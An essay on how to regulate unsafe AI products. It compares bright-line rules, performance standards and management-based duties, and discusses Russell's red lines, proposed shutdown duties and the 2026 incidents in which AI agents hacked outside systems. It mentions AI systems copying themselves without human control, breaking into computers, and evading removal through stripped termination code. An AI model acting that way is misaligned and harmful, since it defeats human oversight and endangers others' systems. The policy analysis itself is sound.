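# Bright-Line Rules and Standards in the Regulation of Unsafe AI Products

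## Rules, standards and the consequences of selling an unsafe product

Bright-line rules and standards are two ways of writing a legal command. "Do not exceed 60 miles an hour" is a bright-line rule because a driver can tell from the speedometer whether they are complying. "Do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard. It has the same purpose, but nobody can be certain what it forbids on a particular drive until a court has considered the weather, traffic and visibility and reached a decision.

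Legislatures now have to choose between rules and standards for artificial intelligence. Some people want AI safety law to consist of precise rules, under which a company that sells an unsafe system owes a known sum and the system leaves the market. Others want lawmakers to state the results they expect and let regulators and courts judge each case. The dispute is partly about substance, but it also arises because "standard" has at least three meanings in this field and because people often treat a legal command as one thing when it has two parts.

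### When a law gets its content

Legal scholars usually separate rules from standards by when each gets its content. According to Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before people act (*ex ante*), while whoever judges people's conduct gives a standard its content afterwards (*ex post*). *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with child custody. Divorcing parents know the outcome before they reach the courthouse under the rule "Mothers are entitled to custody of minor children", but not under the standard "The best interests of the child".

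Timing is a separate matter from detail, as Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed out. A rule can be very simple or very elaborate. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, published in 1983, showed this with three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying:

- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after his sixtieth birthday. (This was, in substance, the American rule at the time.)
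- No one may fly a commercial aircraft if he poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No one may fly a commercial aircraft if he falls into any of the disqualifying categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

The birthday and the tables are both rules, since officials settle their content in advance. "Unreasonable risk" is a standard. Diver compared the three on transparency (whether the words have one agreed meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them without great effort) and congruence (whether the results match the policy). The birthday is by far the most transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let a few fly who should not. The first error, catching harmless conduct, is called over-inclusion, and the second, missing harmful conduct, is called under-inclusion.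 The tables might sort pilots better, but they are hard to use. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems to match the policy, but officials will interpret it differently from one another.

Diver doubted that better drafting could avoid the trade-off. If the authorities kept the age limit but exempted unusually robust sixty-year-olds, they would have to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" would be vague, and a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying an aeroplane.

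In practice, the line between rules and standards blurs. Korobkin described a speed limit that courts sometimes waive for drivers who were speeding to avoid hitting another car or to get a sick friend to hospital. With enough unpredictable exceptions, the limit becomes a standard. Precedent can also create a rule within a standard. A law may require only that a rented flat be "habitable", but once courts are bound by an earlier decision that a flat without heating is uninhabitable, heating is required as a rule. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, went further and complained that scholars don't agree on what the scale measures or where along it a rule becomes a standard. Clermont would rather ask whether a law is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or requires someone to weigh matters of degree. This is a sensible question to ask of any draft AI bill, and it mostly gives the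 same answers as the test of timing. Korobkin thought most laws were still recognisably either rules or standards.

### Three things called "standards"

A legal standard is a command stated in general terms, such as "reasonable care," and whoever judges a case decides what it requires.

A performance standard, which is a separate concept, requires a product or activity to reach a stated result and leaves the method to the firm. It can be vague ("the product must be safe") or exact, as in the noise rules of the Australian state of Victoria. According to EPA Victoria, the state's environmental regulator, music from an outdoor concert generally counts as "aggravated noise", a serious offence, if it averages more than 80 decibels over 15 cumulative minutes at any measurement point in a noise-sensitive area. The promoter may use smaller speakers, turn the stage around or build a barrier, but compliance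 depends on the meter reading, so this performance standard is also a bright line. A pass mark in a prescribed product test works the same way.

A technical standard is a specification that a standards body writes, often with engineers from the industry on its committees. It may be voluntary, or the law may give it some force, commonly by presuming that those who follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. German regulation of workplace noise applies such a presumption to official technical rules, which are similar to technical standards. DGUV's *Legal provisions and technical rules concerning noise at the workplace* explains that an employer who follows these rules may assume that he has met the corresponding requirements of the noise ordinance. The ordinance can then stay general while the technical rules supply the detail.

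In AI law, "standards" can mean judgment by a court, a test with a pass mark, or a document from an engineering committee. Only the first is the opposite of a bright-line rule. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) opposes fixed rules as the main way to regulate AI, and it counts the second kind of standard, "mandatory levels of performance", among those bright lines.

Performance standards have two rivals, and Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted all three by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Design rules (Coglianese and Lazer call them technology-based) apply while the firm is making the product and specify features or steps. Performance standards apply to the output. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage: the firm must study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. A law on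 car brakes could take any of these forms:

- Design: every car must have disc brakes on all four wheels.
- Performance, as a bright line: every car must stop from a stated speed within a stated distance on a dry test track.
- Performance, as a legal standard: every car must be able to stop within a safe distance.
- Management: every maker must work out how its brakes could fail, set down how it will prevent this, keep records and show them to inspectors.

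American meat regulation has been management-based since the 1990s. Coglianese and Lazer describe how a processing company must list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors can look at the plan and the records and take their own samples, but they don't have to approve the plan beforehand. The arrangement combines a loose duty with some fairly precise numerical limits, which the company sets itself.

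Coglianese and Crum see no great difficulty in holding an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other braking system. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because people use it for research, coding, drafting and much else, so there is no single task to test. For that reason, they prefer management duties.

### Trigger and consequence

In *Rules and Standards*, Schlag (1985) reduced every legal directive to the formula "if this, then that". The "if" half is the trigger, the fact or finding that brings about a legal consequence. The "then" half is the consequence, such as a fine, a debt to an injured person or an order to stop selling. In *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, Covey (2016) borrowed an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: if a person drives faster than 55 miles an hour (trigger), that person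 shall pay a fifty-dollar fine (consequence).

Both halves of Schauer's example are fixed, but lawmakers can fix one half and leave the other open. Scholars often assume that the halves are either both fixed or both open. In Covey's own definition, a rule pairs a factual trigger with a set response, and a standard pairs an evaluative trigger with a response that the judge chooses under guidance. Yet in criminal sentencing in the United States, which is Covey's subject, lawmakers have fixed one half without the other on a large scale. For much of American history, a statute named the crime and the maximum penalty, and the judge chose a sentence within that limit. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, complained in 1972 that similar people were receiving widely different sentences for similar crimes. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and legislatures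 also passed mandatory minimums, under which a given type or number of convictions led to a set penalty. These reforms changed how sentences were set for crimes such as robbery without having to redefine the crimes.

The federal sentencing guidelines had mixed results. Covey cites research showing that sentences became more consistent, with the expected gap between two judges' average sentences falling from 17 percent before the guidelines to 11 percent in their early years. Covey also cites evidence that racial disparities grew under the more rigid system. Several federal judges resigned in protest at its harshness, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. A fixed consequence, like a fixed trigger, can evidently be over-inclusive, because it gives the same penalty to people whom a judge would have sentenced differently.

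Either half can be fixed or left to judgment, which gives four combinations. The examples below use an imaginary electric heater and invented figures.

| | Consequence fixed | Consequence left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fixed** | If the casing goes above 70°C in the prescribed test, the maker pays $500 for each heater sold and must stop selling it. | If the casing goes above 70°C in the prescribed test, the regulator decides whether to warn, fine or order a recall. |
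| **Trigger left to judgment** | If a court finds the heater unreasonably dangerous, the maker pays $500 for each heater sold. | If a court finds that the maker failed to take reasonable care, the maker pays whatever damages the court assesses. |

Advocates of bright lines with known liability want the top-left cell for AI. Their opponents fall in both rows of the right-hand column, because a performance standard may be exact or vague and case-by-case enforcement is compatible with either. The mixed cells are less familiar but workable. A maker in the top-right cell knows where the line is but can only guess at the consequences of crossing it, as many companies do under the European Union's AI Act. A maker in the bottom-left cell knows the consequences but has to guess where the line is.

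These categories are matters of degree. A fine "between $100 and $1,000", for example, is partly fixed. A consequence is fully fixed only if it follows from the trigger without further discretion, which is a hard condition to meet because somebody normally has to decide whether to bring a case. If the regulator tests few heaters and lets most offenders off, the top-left cell describes the law as written but not as enforced. Korobkin made the same point about triggers, arguing that a rule has in effect become a standard when officials enforce it rarely or at random.

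### What the law can do about an unsafe product

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court imposes it when an injured person sues and proves that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. The test is what a "reasonable person" would have done, which Korobkin called close to a pure standard because it specifies no fact that decides the case. Such a standard is useful when technology changes quickly. A safety device may be too expensive to justify one year and cheap the next. A duty to take every precaution worth its cost would then require makers to fit the device, whereas a rule allowing them to leave it out would have to be amended.

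Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, so a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The injured person must still prove harm and its cause, and the court still acts after the event. In product cases, the claimant generally must also prove that the product had a defect. American courts commonly recognise three kinds: a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from the intended design; a defect in the design itself; and inadequate instructions or warnings. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

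Strict liability is usually not a bright-line rule, because "strict" means only that fault is irrelevant. A court can establish a manufacturing flaw fairly mechanically by comparing the broken unit with the blueprint. Deciding whether a design was too dangerous requires judgment, often with expert witnesses on both sides, and the court must then set damages for the injury. Ordinary strict liability for a defective design therefore belongs in the bottom-right cell, next to negligence. To move it to the top-left cell, a legislature would have to specify in advance both which facts make a product defective and what the maker then owes.

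Statutory damages are sums that a legislature sets in a statute, either as a flat amount for each violation or as a range. A court awards them to a claimant who proves the violation. Some statutes don't require the claimant to prove how much he lost, or that he lost any money at all. Under those statutes, a court can award damages for conduct that has not yet done measurable harm.

An administrative fine is paid to the state. A regulator normally imposes it, and the company can usually challenge it in court. Because the fine is for a breach of duty, the regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The amount may depend on a fixed schedule or on the regulator's view of how serious the breach was.

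Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while a recall also deals with the units customers already have, by retrieving, repairing or disabling them. Companies often do both voluntarily, sometimes under pressure from a regulator. Otherwise the regulator orders them to act or, in some legal systems, has to ask a court for an order. Neither measure requires an injury first, although an injury often reveals the danger.

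A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and it can do so before harm occurs if the threat is serious enough. Judges have the most discretion here. Clermont traced how American courts have struggled to state the test for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order granted before a full trial. They have tried a list of four conditions, then a sliding scale on which strength in one makes up for weakness in another, then sets of alternatives. Clermont prefers to ask whether wrongly refusing the injunction would be expected to do more harm than wrongly granting it. A judge who must decide on incomplete evidence whether to halt sales of a product makes that comparison even if the legal test doesn't call for it.

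### Measuring success

Any claim that one of these arrangements works better needs a measure, such as compliance (the share of firms or products that meet the legal requirement) or safety (how much harm occurs). Coglianese and Lazer used the second kind when they defined a regulation's effectiveness as its impact on the social goal behind it. They treated whether the benefit was worth the cost as a separate question.

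Measures of compliance and safety can give very different results. An airline that retires every pilot at 60 complies perfectly with a rule requiring it, but that is not evidence that 60 was the right age. Every meat plant in a country can have the required plan on file while some still ship contaminated meat. Compliance with a legal standard is hard even to count, because nobody knows for certain who has complied until a court rules. Comparisons based on compliance therefore tend to make bright-line rules look better than they are, since violations of them are easy to see and count. Comparing safety instead requires injury records, which may not exist for a new technology.

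For AI systems, the questions are which triggers the law should fix in advance, which consequences should follow automatically, and whether to judge the result by how many developers comply or by how much harm their systems do.

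## The case for bright lines with fixed consequences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for bright lines in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). He pointed out that governments already require sellers in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and food to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before putting it on the market. Russell wanted the same requirement for AI, and said "If that's not possible, so be it" of developers who could not meet it.

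The hard part was choosing the criteria. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a test that would catch only the systems that threaten human survival. Nor could anyone supply a design template with reasonably guaranteed safety, of the sort that exists for standard nuclear plants. He proposed instead a list of things that no system on the market may do:

- copy itself without human control (self-replication);
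- break into other computer systems;
- help people to develop biological or chemical weapons;
- defame real people;
- reveal proprietary or secret information from its training data, a line that Russell put forward more tentatively.

A system that did any of these things would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. Providers would have to build in a working method of shutting down the system and any copies, and use it if the system replicated itself or broke into other computers. Russell called staying within these lines necessary but not sufficient for safety.

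Russell expected developers to object that compliance was too hard because a language model cannot tell true from false and only aims to be helpful. "This is no excuse," he told the senators in his opening statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation*. He also thought the difficulty was useful because it would push developers to do more research on making their systems predictable and controllable. Russell and eight colleagues made this a design principle in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), where they wrote that a good line should require much more of a developer than a simple output filter. It should also be clear, concern obviously unacceptable conduct, and apply everywhere. Not all of the nine lines they discussed met these criteria. For instance, whether a chatbot's answer counts as advice on weapons depends partly on what the user already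 knows.

### Other versions of the proposal

In August 2023, three American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published *Zero Trust AI Governance*. The framework would mostly ban uses of AI: emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. Companies would have to prove that everything else was not harmful before releasing it. Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, called it "fiction" that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate.

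Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, endorsed those bans before the same Senate subcommittee that September. His *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog, 2023) described transparency rules, bias audits, ethical principles and consent forms as "half measures", which are worth having but can persuade lawmakers that they have done enough. He gave the example of facial recognition, where lawmakers and industry talked about transparency, ethics and consent while companies collected every face they could find online. Hartzog wanted outright bans on the most dangerous systems and suggested requiring a license before companies could enter the market. He also wanted broad duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which are standards rather than bright-line rules.

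The phrase "red lines" spread internationally after Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists agreed on a set of them at a meeting in Beijing, described in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In September 2025 two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Russell and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" lines by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples but do not endorse any particular line.

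Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, only partly fits this group. Wright (2026) reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* her view that the authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She was calling for the use of existing law, much of which consists of standards. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, she went further, saying Congress must legislate, as it had for railroads, medicines and nuclear power.

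Several senators of both parties also pressed for civil and criminal liability around the end of September 2026, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Some opponents of regulation favor liability instead. Marcus (2026) objected in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that liability and regulation belong together.

| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence |
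|---|---|---|
| Russell | Mostly fixed, by a list of forbidden behaviours | Withdrawal fixed; fines optional |
| AI Now Institute and partners | Fixed for banned practices; for other systems, tests vary | No release without proof; penalties mostly open |
| Hartzog | Fixed for banned practices; open for duties of loyalty and care | Mostly open |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Fixed by a future treaty | Left to national governments |
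| Khan | Mostly open, under existing law | Left to enforcers and courts |

Russell comes closest to fixing both halves, but neither he nor the others name a sum of money. A law that imposes a known debt and automatic withdrawal for an unsafe system goes a step beyond their proposals. The case for such a law rests on six premises, most of which they share.

### Firms can price a known consequence

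Before releasing a model, a company has to estimate what a breach would cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that it must withdraw any model found to have crossed a line. Withdrawal would lose it $2 billion in sales, and its engineers see a 5 percent chance that the model will cross the line and someone will notice. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. If the consequence is instead a lawsuit that might cost nothing or a fortune several years later, managers can more easily persuade themselves that it will cost nothing.

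Russell relied on this kind of incentive at the hearing. According to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023), he wanted companies to recall an offending system until they could show that the violation would not happen again. This would give them good reason to find out how their systems work, or to redesign them if they couldn't find out.

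But a company that knows the penalty for a breach in advance can also decide to break the rule and pay. A fixed fine that would ruin a start-up may be a minor expense for one of the largest developers. This is why withdrawing the product matters so much in Russell's version. The company loses the revenue it hoped to earn from the breach, and keeps losing it until it solves the problem. The penalty also grows with the product's success, without an official setting the amount.

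That deals with fines that are too low, but not with the 5 percent. Russell himself says that nobody understands the internal workings of large language models, so their developers can't estimate the chance of a breach with much confidence. If the consequence is fixed, they know the penalty for a breach but still not how likely one is. Russell would presumably reply that they should find out how likely it is before selling anything.

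### Vague duties favour whoever has the best lawyers

Fairness has many mathematical definitions, so a law that only requires an AI system to be "fair" lets each company pick the one it already meets. Hartzog warned that this would produce self-serving definitions, and Russell asked for precise definitions for the same reason. Hartzog also thought industry had already turned audits, assessments and certifications into "a managerial box-checking exercise". The AI Now Institute and its partners added that complicated audit regimes overburden small businesses and strengthen the industry's leaders.

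The complaint about audits supports a different conclusion from the complaint about fairness. A duty to file an annual audit is a bright line. If it fails, that is because a company can file the audit without making the product safer. Hartzog's evidence on this point is a reason to regulate the product as well as require audits, which either a bright-line rule or a well-drafted standard could do.

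Good lawyers can also exploit rules by advising a company to build something just outside a definition, and definitions go out of date. Hartzog's later article, *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), accepts much of this. It contrasts technology-specific rules, which may become outdated, with American consumer protection standards that are nearly a century old and still work against misleading privacy policies and weak data security.

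The article proposes a broad duty of loyalty to cover new forms of abuse, with specific rules beneath it that would leave companies "less wiggle room" in situations lawmakers already understand. This design is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that bright lines are enough on their own.

### Companies can outspend regulators and capture them

Russell told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect. He said this was about ten times the National Science Foundation's funding, and concluded that no government agency could match the industry's resources. An agency with fewer resources than the companies it regulates will find it easier to check a fact than to prove that a company acted unreasonably.

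Discretion also gives companies and politicians decisions to influence. Khan made this point about the FTC, her former agency, which had just opened an investigation into AI companies. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she advised taking the investigation with "a huge grain of salt" because the agency's chair had said that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. If consequences are automatic, there are fewer decisions to influence.

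However, companies can also capture the drafting of the rules. Established developers would welcome a line that they already meet and newcomers cannot. Alvaro Bedoya, another former FTC commissioner, voiced a similar suspicion in September 2026, when he accused AI leaders of using talk of extinction to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies".

An agency also needs expertise to apply a line. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who testified alongside Russell, said that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" unless somebody could measure the risk. Russell wanted a new federal agency with power to make rules, because AI was changing too quickly for Congress to keep up. He pointed out that the European Union had to add a section on large language models to its AI Act because nobody had considered them when drafting began. But each time an agency revises its lines,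 lobbyists get another chance to move them.

Advocates of bright lines propose two remedies for regulatory capture. The AI Now Institute and its partners would bar the dominant cloud computing companies from owning large-scale commercial AI products, which would reduce the power of the companies most likely to capture regulators. *Against AI Half Measures* would let individuals sue, so that enforcement would not depend on one agency. Both might help, but they would help just as much under a system of standards.

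### A fixed consequence is a credible threat

Days before Russell testified, the leading AI companies had promised the White House to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour. He wanted such behaviour to lead to a product's removal from the market instead. Three years later, AI leaders signed another voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally" binding, and Khan responded that self-regulation by big technology companies had already failed. A company will take a threatened penalty more seriously if it cannot hope to negotiate it afterwards.

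A company may take a threatened penalty less seriously if it expects no official to impose something so severe. In one of Russell's own examples, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. Under Russell's rule, that statement should have taken ChatGPT off the market for everyone. An official who knew this would have strong reasons not to record a breach. He could delay the investigation, blame the user's prompt or decide that the statement was not quite defamatory. Officials would therefore still have discretion over whether to find a breach, even though the legislature had removed their discretion over the penalty.

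Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors listed "overly punitive measures" among the problems of enforcement. Their requirement that a violation be obviously unacceptable partly addresses this problem, because an official will find it easier to withdraw a system that has attacked a power grid than one that has libelled a mayor. By that reasoning, defamation probably doesn't belong on the list of bright lines.

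A temporary withdrawal, as in Russell's recall proposal, would also be easier to impose. It would start automatically, but an official would have to decide when to end it by judging whether the company has shown that the violation will not recur.

A more radical answer is to rely less on the official. Under Russell's shutdown duty, the provider must act as soon as it detects the forbidden behaviour. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposes that every copy of an open-source model, which anyone can download and run, should register itself and carry code that lets a regulator terminate it. The regulator would still have to decide to use that code, and a determined user might remove it.

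Agencies sometimes impose severe sanctions. The AI Now Institute and its partners cite FTC orders that forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. But the FTC chose those cases one at a time, so we can't tell from them whether it would have acted as readily if every violation had required deletion.

### A line puts the burden of proof on the maker

Negligence law puts the burden of proof on the injured person, who often needs evidence that only the developer holds. Advocates of bright lines want the developer to prove safety before release. Ben Winters of EPIC, quoted by CyberScoop, wanted companies to be subject to "specific bright-line rules" and to bear the burden of showing that their products are safe.

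The favourite comparison among supporters of bright lines is with medicines. A drug company pays for laboratory work, animal tests and three phases of clinical trials before it applies for approval, and it accepts from the start that it may have nothing to sell. Only about one in ten of the drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

Specific lines make it easier to ask for proof. Russell acknowledged in December 2023 that "safe" was too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. A developer can at least understand what it would mean to prove that a system will not copy itself.

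A developer may be unable to prove that a model will never misbehave, because tests can reveal misbehavior but clean results do not rule it out. Russell noted that training with human feedback made forbidden answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. If regulators had demanded strict proof in 2023, they would have had to keep every large language model off the market, and they would probably have to do so today.

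Russell accepts that result when he says "so be it." His position is consistent, but legislators may be unwilling to follow it. The World Economic Forum article he co-wrote calls formal proof the "gold standard" but also accepts a softer test, the safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A regulator would have to decide whether the argument was convincing, so the trigger would be a legal standard.

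Drug approval works in much the same way. Reviewers weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, and the bright line is the default rule that a company cannot sell the medicine without approval. The AI Now Institute and its partners say they are not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", and they concede that a hiring tool and a general-purpose model need substantially different tests. A legislature could therefore shift the burden of proof to developers without adopting bright-line safety criteria.

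### Equal treatment slows a race to cut corners

A company that would prefer to test its model for another three months may release it now because it expects a rival to release its own now. Khan found a legal answer to this problem in a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Keppel*. The Court condemned competition that takes business from rivals unless they adopt "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". She argued that AI developers might break the existing ban on unfair methods of competition if they behaved dangerously while knowing that rivals might feel compelled to follow.

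Hartzog saw the same pressure in facial recognition, where large technology companies at first held back their most dangerous tools. He doubted that all of them could keep holding them back forever with so much money available. If the same bright-line rule binds every company, none gains by being the first to break it.

A bright line has to cover every developer, but a company can move to a country with weaker law, and people can copy an open-source model anywhere. Russell admitted that policing the spread of software was "essentially impossible". Even within one country, the same consequence can affect companies very unequally, because a large company may survive withdrawing one model while a start-up with a single product may not.

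Russell's long-term solution was to control hardware. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, so governments could require that computers run only software that comes with a proof of its safety. He acknowledged that this would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

The organisers of the Global Call prefer a treaty, backed by national laws and an international body that checks compliance. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Those stockpiles, however, belonged to governments that could count them and had promised to give them up, whereas AI models are commercial products that their owners want to keep selling.

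The organisers report that participants in six international workshops independently identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking. It is harder to agree on specific lines within those areas. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that find and exploit software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". An inspector could not apply this rule until someone had decided whose patching cycles count and how long an agent must stay ahead of them.

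## The case for performance standards and case-by-case enforcement

Many opponents of bright lines would also like to stop AI agents from hacking, but they doubt that anyone knows enough yet to write a precise rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues make this argument for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024, revised August 2025). They want governments to begin with broad commands, watch closely how developers carry them out, and write more precise rules as knowledge improves.

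### How specific should a requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues call a broad command, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", a "principle". A rule might instead tell developers to test a system for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Principles and rules lie at opposite ends of a spectrum of specificity, and requirements in the same law can fall at different points on it. For example, a law can be vague about testing and exact about reporting.

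The spectrum measures only how specific the wording is, so it puts legal standards, loosely worded performance standards and management duties close together, although they require different things of a company. This can be misleading. For instance, the chapter gives crash testing for cars as an example of principle-based regulation, but a crash test with a prescribed procedure and a pass mark is a bright line.

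Requirements usually become more specific as they pass from legislation to regulations and then to voluntary technical standards. Policymakers therefore have to decide how specific a requirement should be at most, and who should fill in the detail. On how specific to be, the chapter suggests asking:

- how well people understand the risk;
- whether they know what conduct would reduce it;
- how much legal certainty matters;
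- how closely the companies' incentives match the purpose of the law.

Policymakers decide who should write the detailed requirements by comparing how much legislators, regulators and standards bodies know, how quickly each can update the requirements, whose interests each serves and whether a higher authority can oversee it. If industry dominates a standards body and mainly wants to cut compliance costs, the regulator should write more of the requirements itself.

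Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluation, in which a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to acquire a biological weapon. The results depend heavily on elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do. A tester who writes better prompts, gives the model software tools or trains it a little further may find an ability that another tester missed. There was no settled method, the best approach differed from model to model, and a developer's own staff usually knew the most about evaluation. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the duty abstract at all three levels. A law might list the kinds of capability to test for and require that testers be independent and that the results inform the decision to release, but leave the choice of tests open.

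Security controls fell nearer the middle of the spectrum. They protect a model from theft, especially its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Nobody was sure which AI-specific attacks would succeed, and good security depends on the details of each company's systems. But national security agencies know a great deal about resisting foreign spies, some of it classified, and experts had already drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines. Regulators and standards bodies could use that knowledge to specify some of the details. Reporting duties could be more specific still, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it.

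The chapter calls its method "a rather coarse tool", and two careful people could answer the same questions and put a requirement in different places. The questions also leave out an issue that matters to Russell, which is whether the company should have to wait or the public should bear the risk of harm when no one knows if a model is safe. Russell would keep an unproven model off the market, while Schuett and colleagues, faced with the same ignorance, would let the developer choose its safety measures under supervision and carry on. Part of their disagreement is about who should bear the burden of not knowing, and better evidence about elicitation won't settle that part.

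The chapter focuses on what should trigger enforcement and does not choose a single consequence. It mentions fines, liability, licences and removal from the market, and says governments will probably need several of them. Automatic withdrawal would fit its argument badly, because a company could lose its main product for breaching a duty that nobody had spelled out.

### The seven assumptions in late 2026

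Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their advice and acknowledged that relying more on rules might be better if any of them was wrong. The technology has changed a great deal since then.

- A: Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly. This still holds for most risks, especially now that models work as agents, sometimes in large teams. Hacking is a partial exception. AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, so legislators have real incidents to draft from. That favours a rule on hacking.
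- B: Many safety practices are new. Methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect, which is a good reason not to prescribe one. Testing before release is more familiar. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt policies on what they would do if a model showed dangerous capabilities. A law could now make testing compulsory and leave the choice of tests open.
- C: Developers are best placed to invent safety measures. Their advantage has probably grown, because they have stronger models than the ones they release and use AI for an increasing share of their research. The chapter infers that rules would discourage invention by dictating the measures. That is a fair objection to design rules, but it hardly touches Russell's list of forbidden behaviours, which dictates no measures.
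- D: Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Competition still rewards an early release, so this holds. The chapter admits that it could favour either approach, since a company that would stretch a vague principle would also hunt for loopholes in a rule.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and information. This also holds, and unreleased models make it worse. It is a reason for regulators not to write detailed tests, but it is equally a reason to doubt that they can supervise well.
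- F: Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is the most doubtful of the seven. People can often spot a bad plan without being able to write a good one. But an official who doesn't know how to elicit a model's abilities may not notice that the company's testers failed to do so. Officials also have to repeat the judgment for every new model, and the leading companies now release them in quick succession.
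- G: Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The chapter named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with customers in the millions and values in the billions. The leading companies are much bigger now, so the assumption is safer for them than it was. It is less safe for smaller companies whose models are some months behind, if the law covers them too.

The changes since 2024 therefore support firmer rules on hacking and on whether a company tests its models at all, but not yet detailed rules on how to test. The doubt about F is more awkward because the whole plan relies on officials who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. If they can't, crude rules may protect people better than subtle principles, because officials could at least apply the rules.

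Schuett and colleagues expected the law to become more rule-based as good practices emerged and regulators gained capacity. They thought more rules would make sense once adequate safety measures existed, people outside the companies could devise comparable ones, and legal certainty had become a priority. At that point a legislature might ban specific model capabilities, much as Russell proposed in 2023.

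The chapter's own historical example ran in the opposite direction. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, then moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and yet seemed too burdensome. The chapter notes that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators begin by knowing less.

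The chapter sets no date or test for moving to rules, so a company that is comfortable with a vague duty can always say that the science is not ready. A legislature could reduce this problem by making the regulator review each requirement at fixed intervals and give reasons for leaving it vague.

### Making developers manage their own risks

Coglianese and Crum have a more lasting objection to bright lines, which is that AI is too varied for fixed rules to be the main way of regulating it. More research won't make it less varied. Regulators have to generalise, which works when products are alike and cause similar problems for well-understood reasons. But AI products differ in their design, training data and uses, and they keep changing.

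A rule can also miss its purpose in ways its drafters did not expect. If a legislature forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban may make things worse if it stops a developer from checking whether its model treats racial groups differently.

Exact performance standards might not do much better. Coglianese and Crum point out that the harmful outputs of a general-purpose model may be too numerous to list, too hard to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor. A standard exact enough to test will therefore cover only a small part of what the model does. Covering everything requires a broad standard, such as "keep risks acceptable", and someone must then decide in each case whether it has been met.

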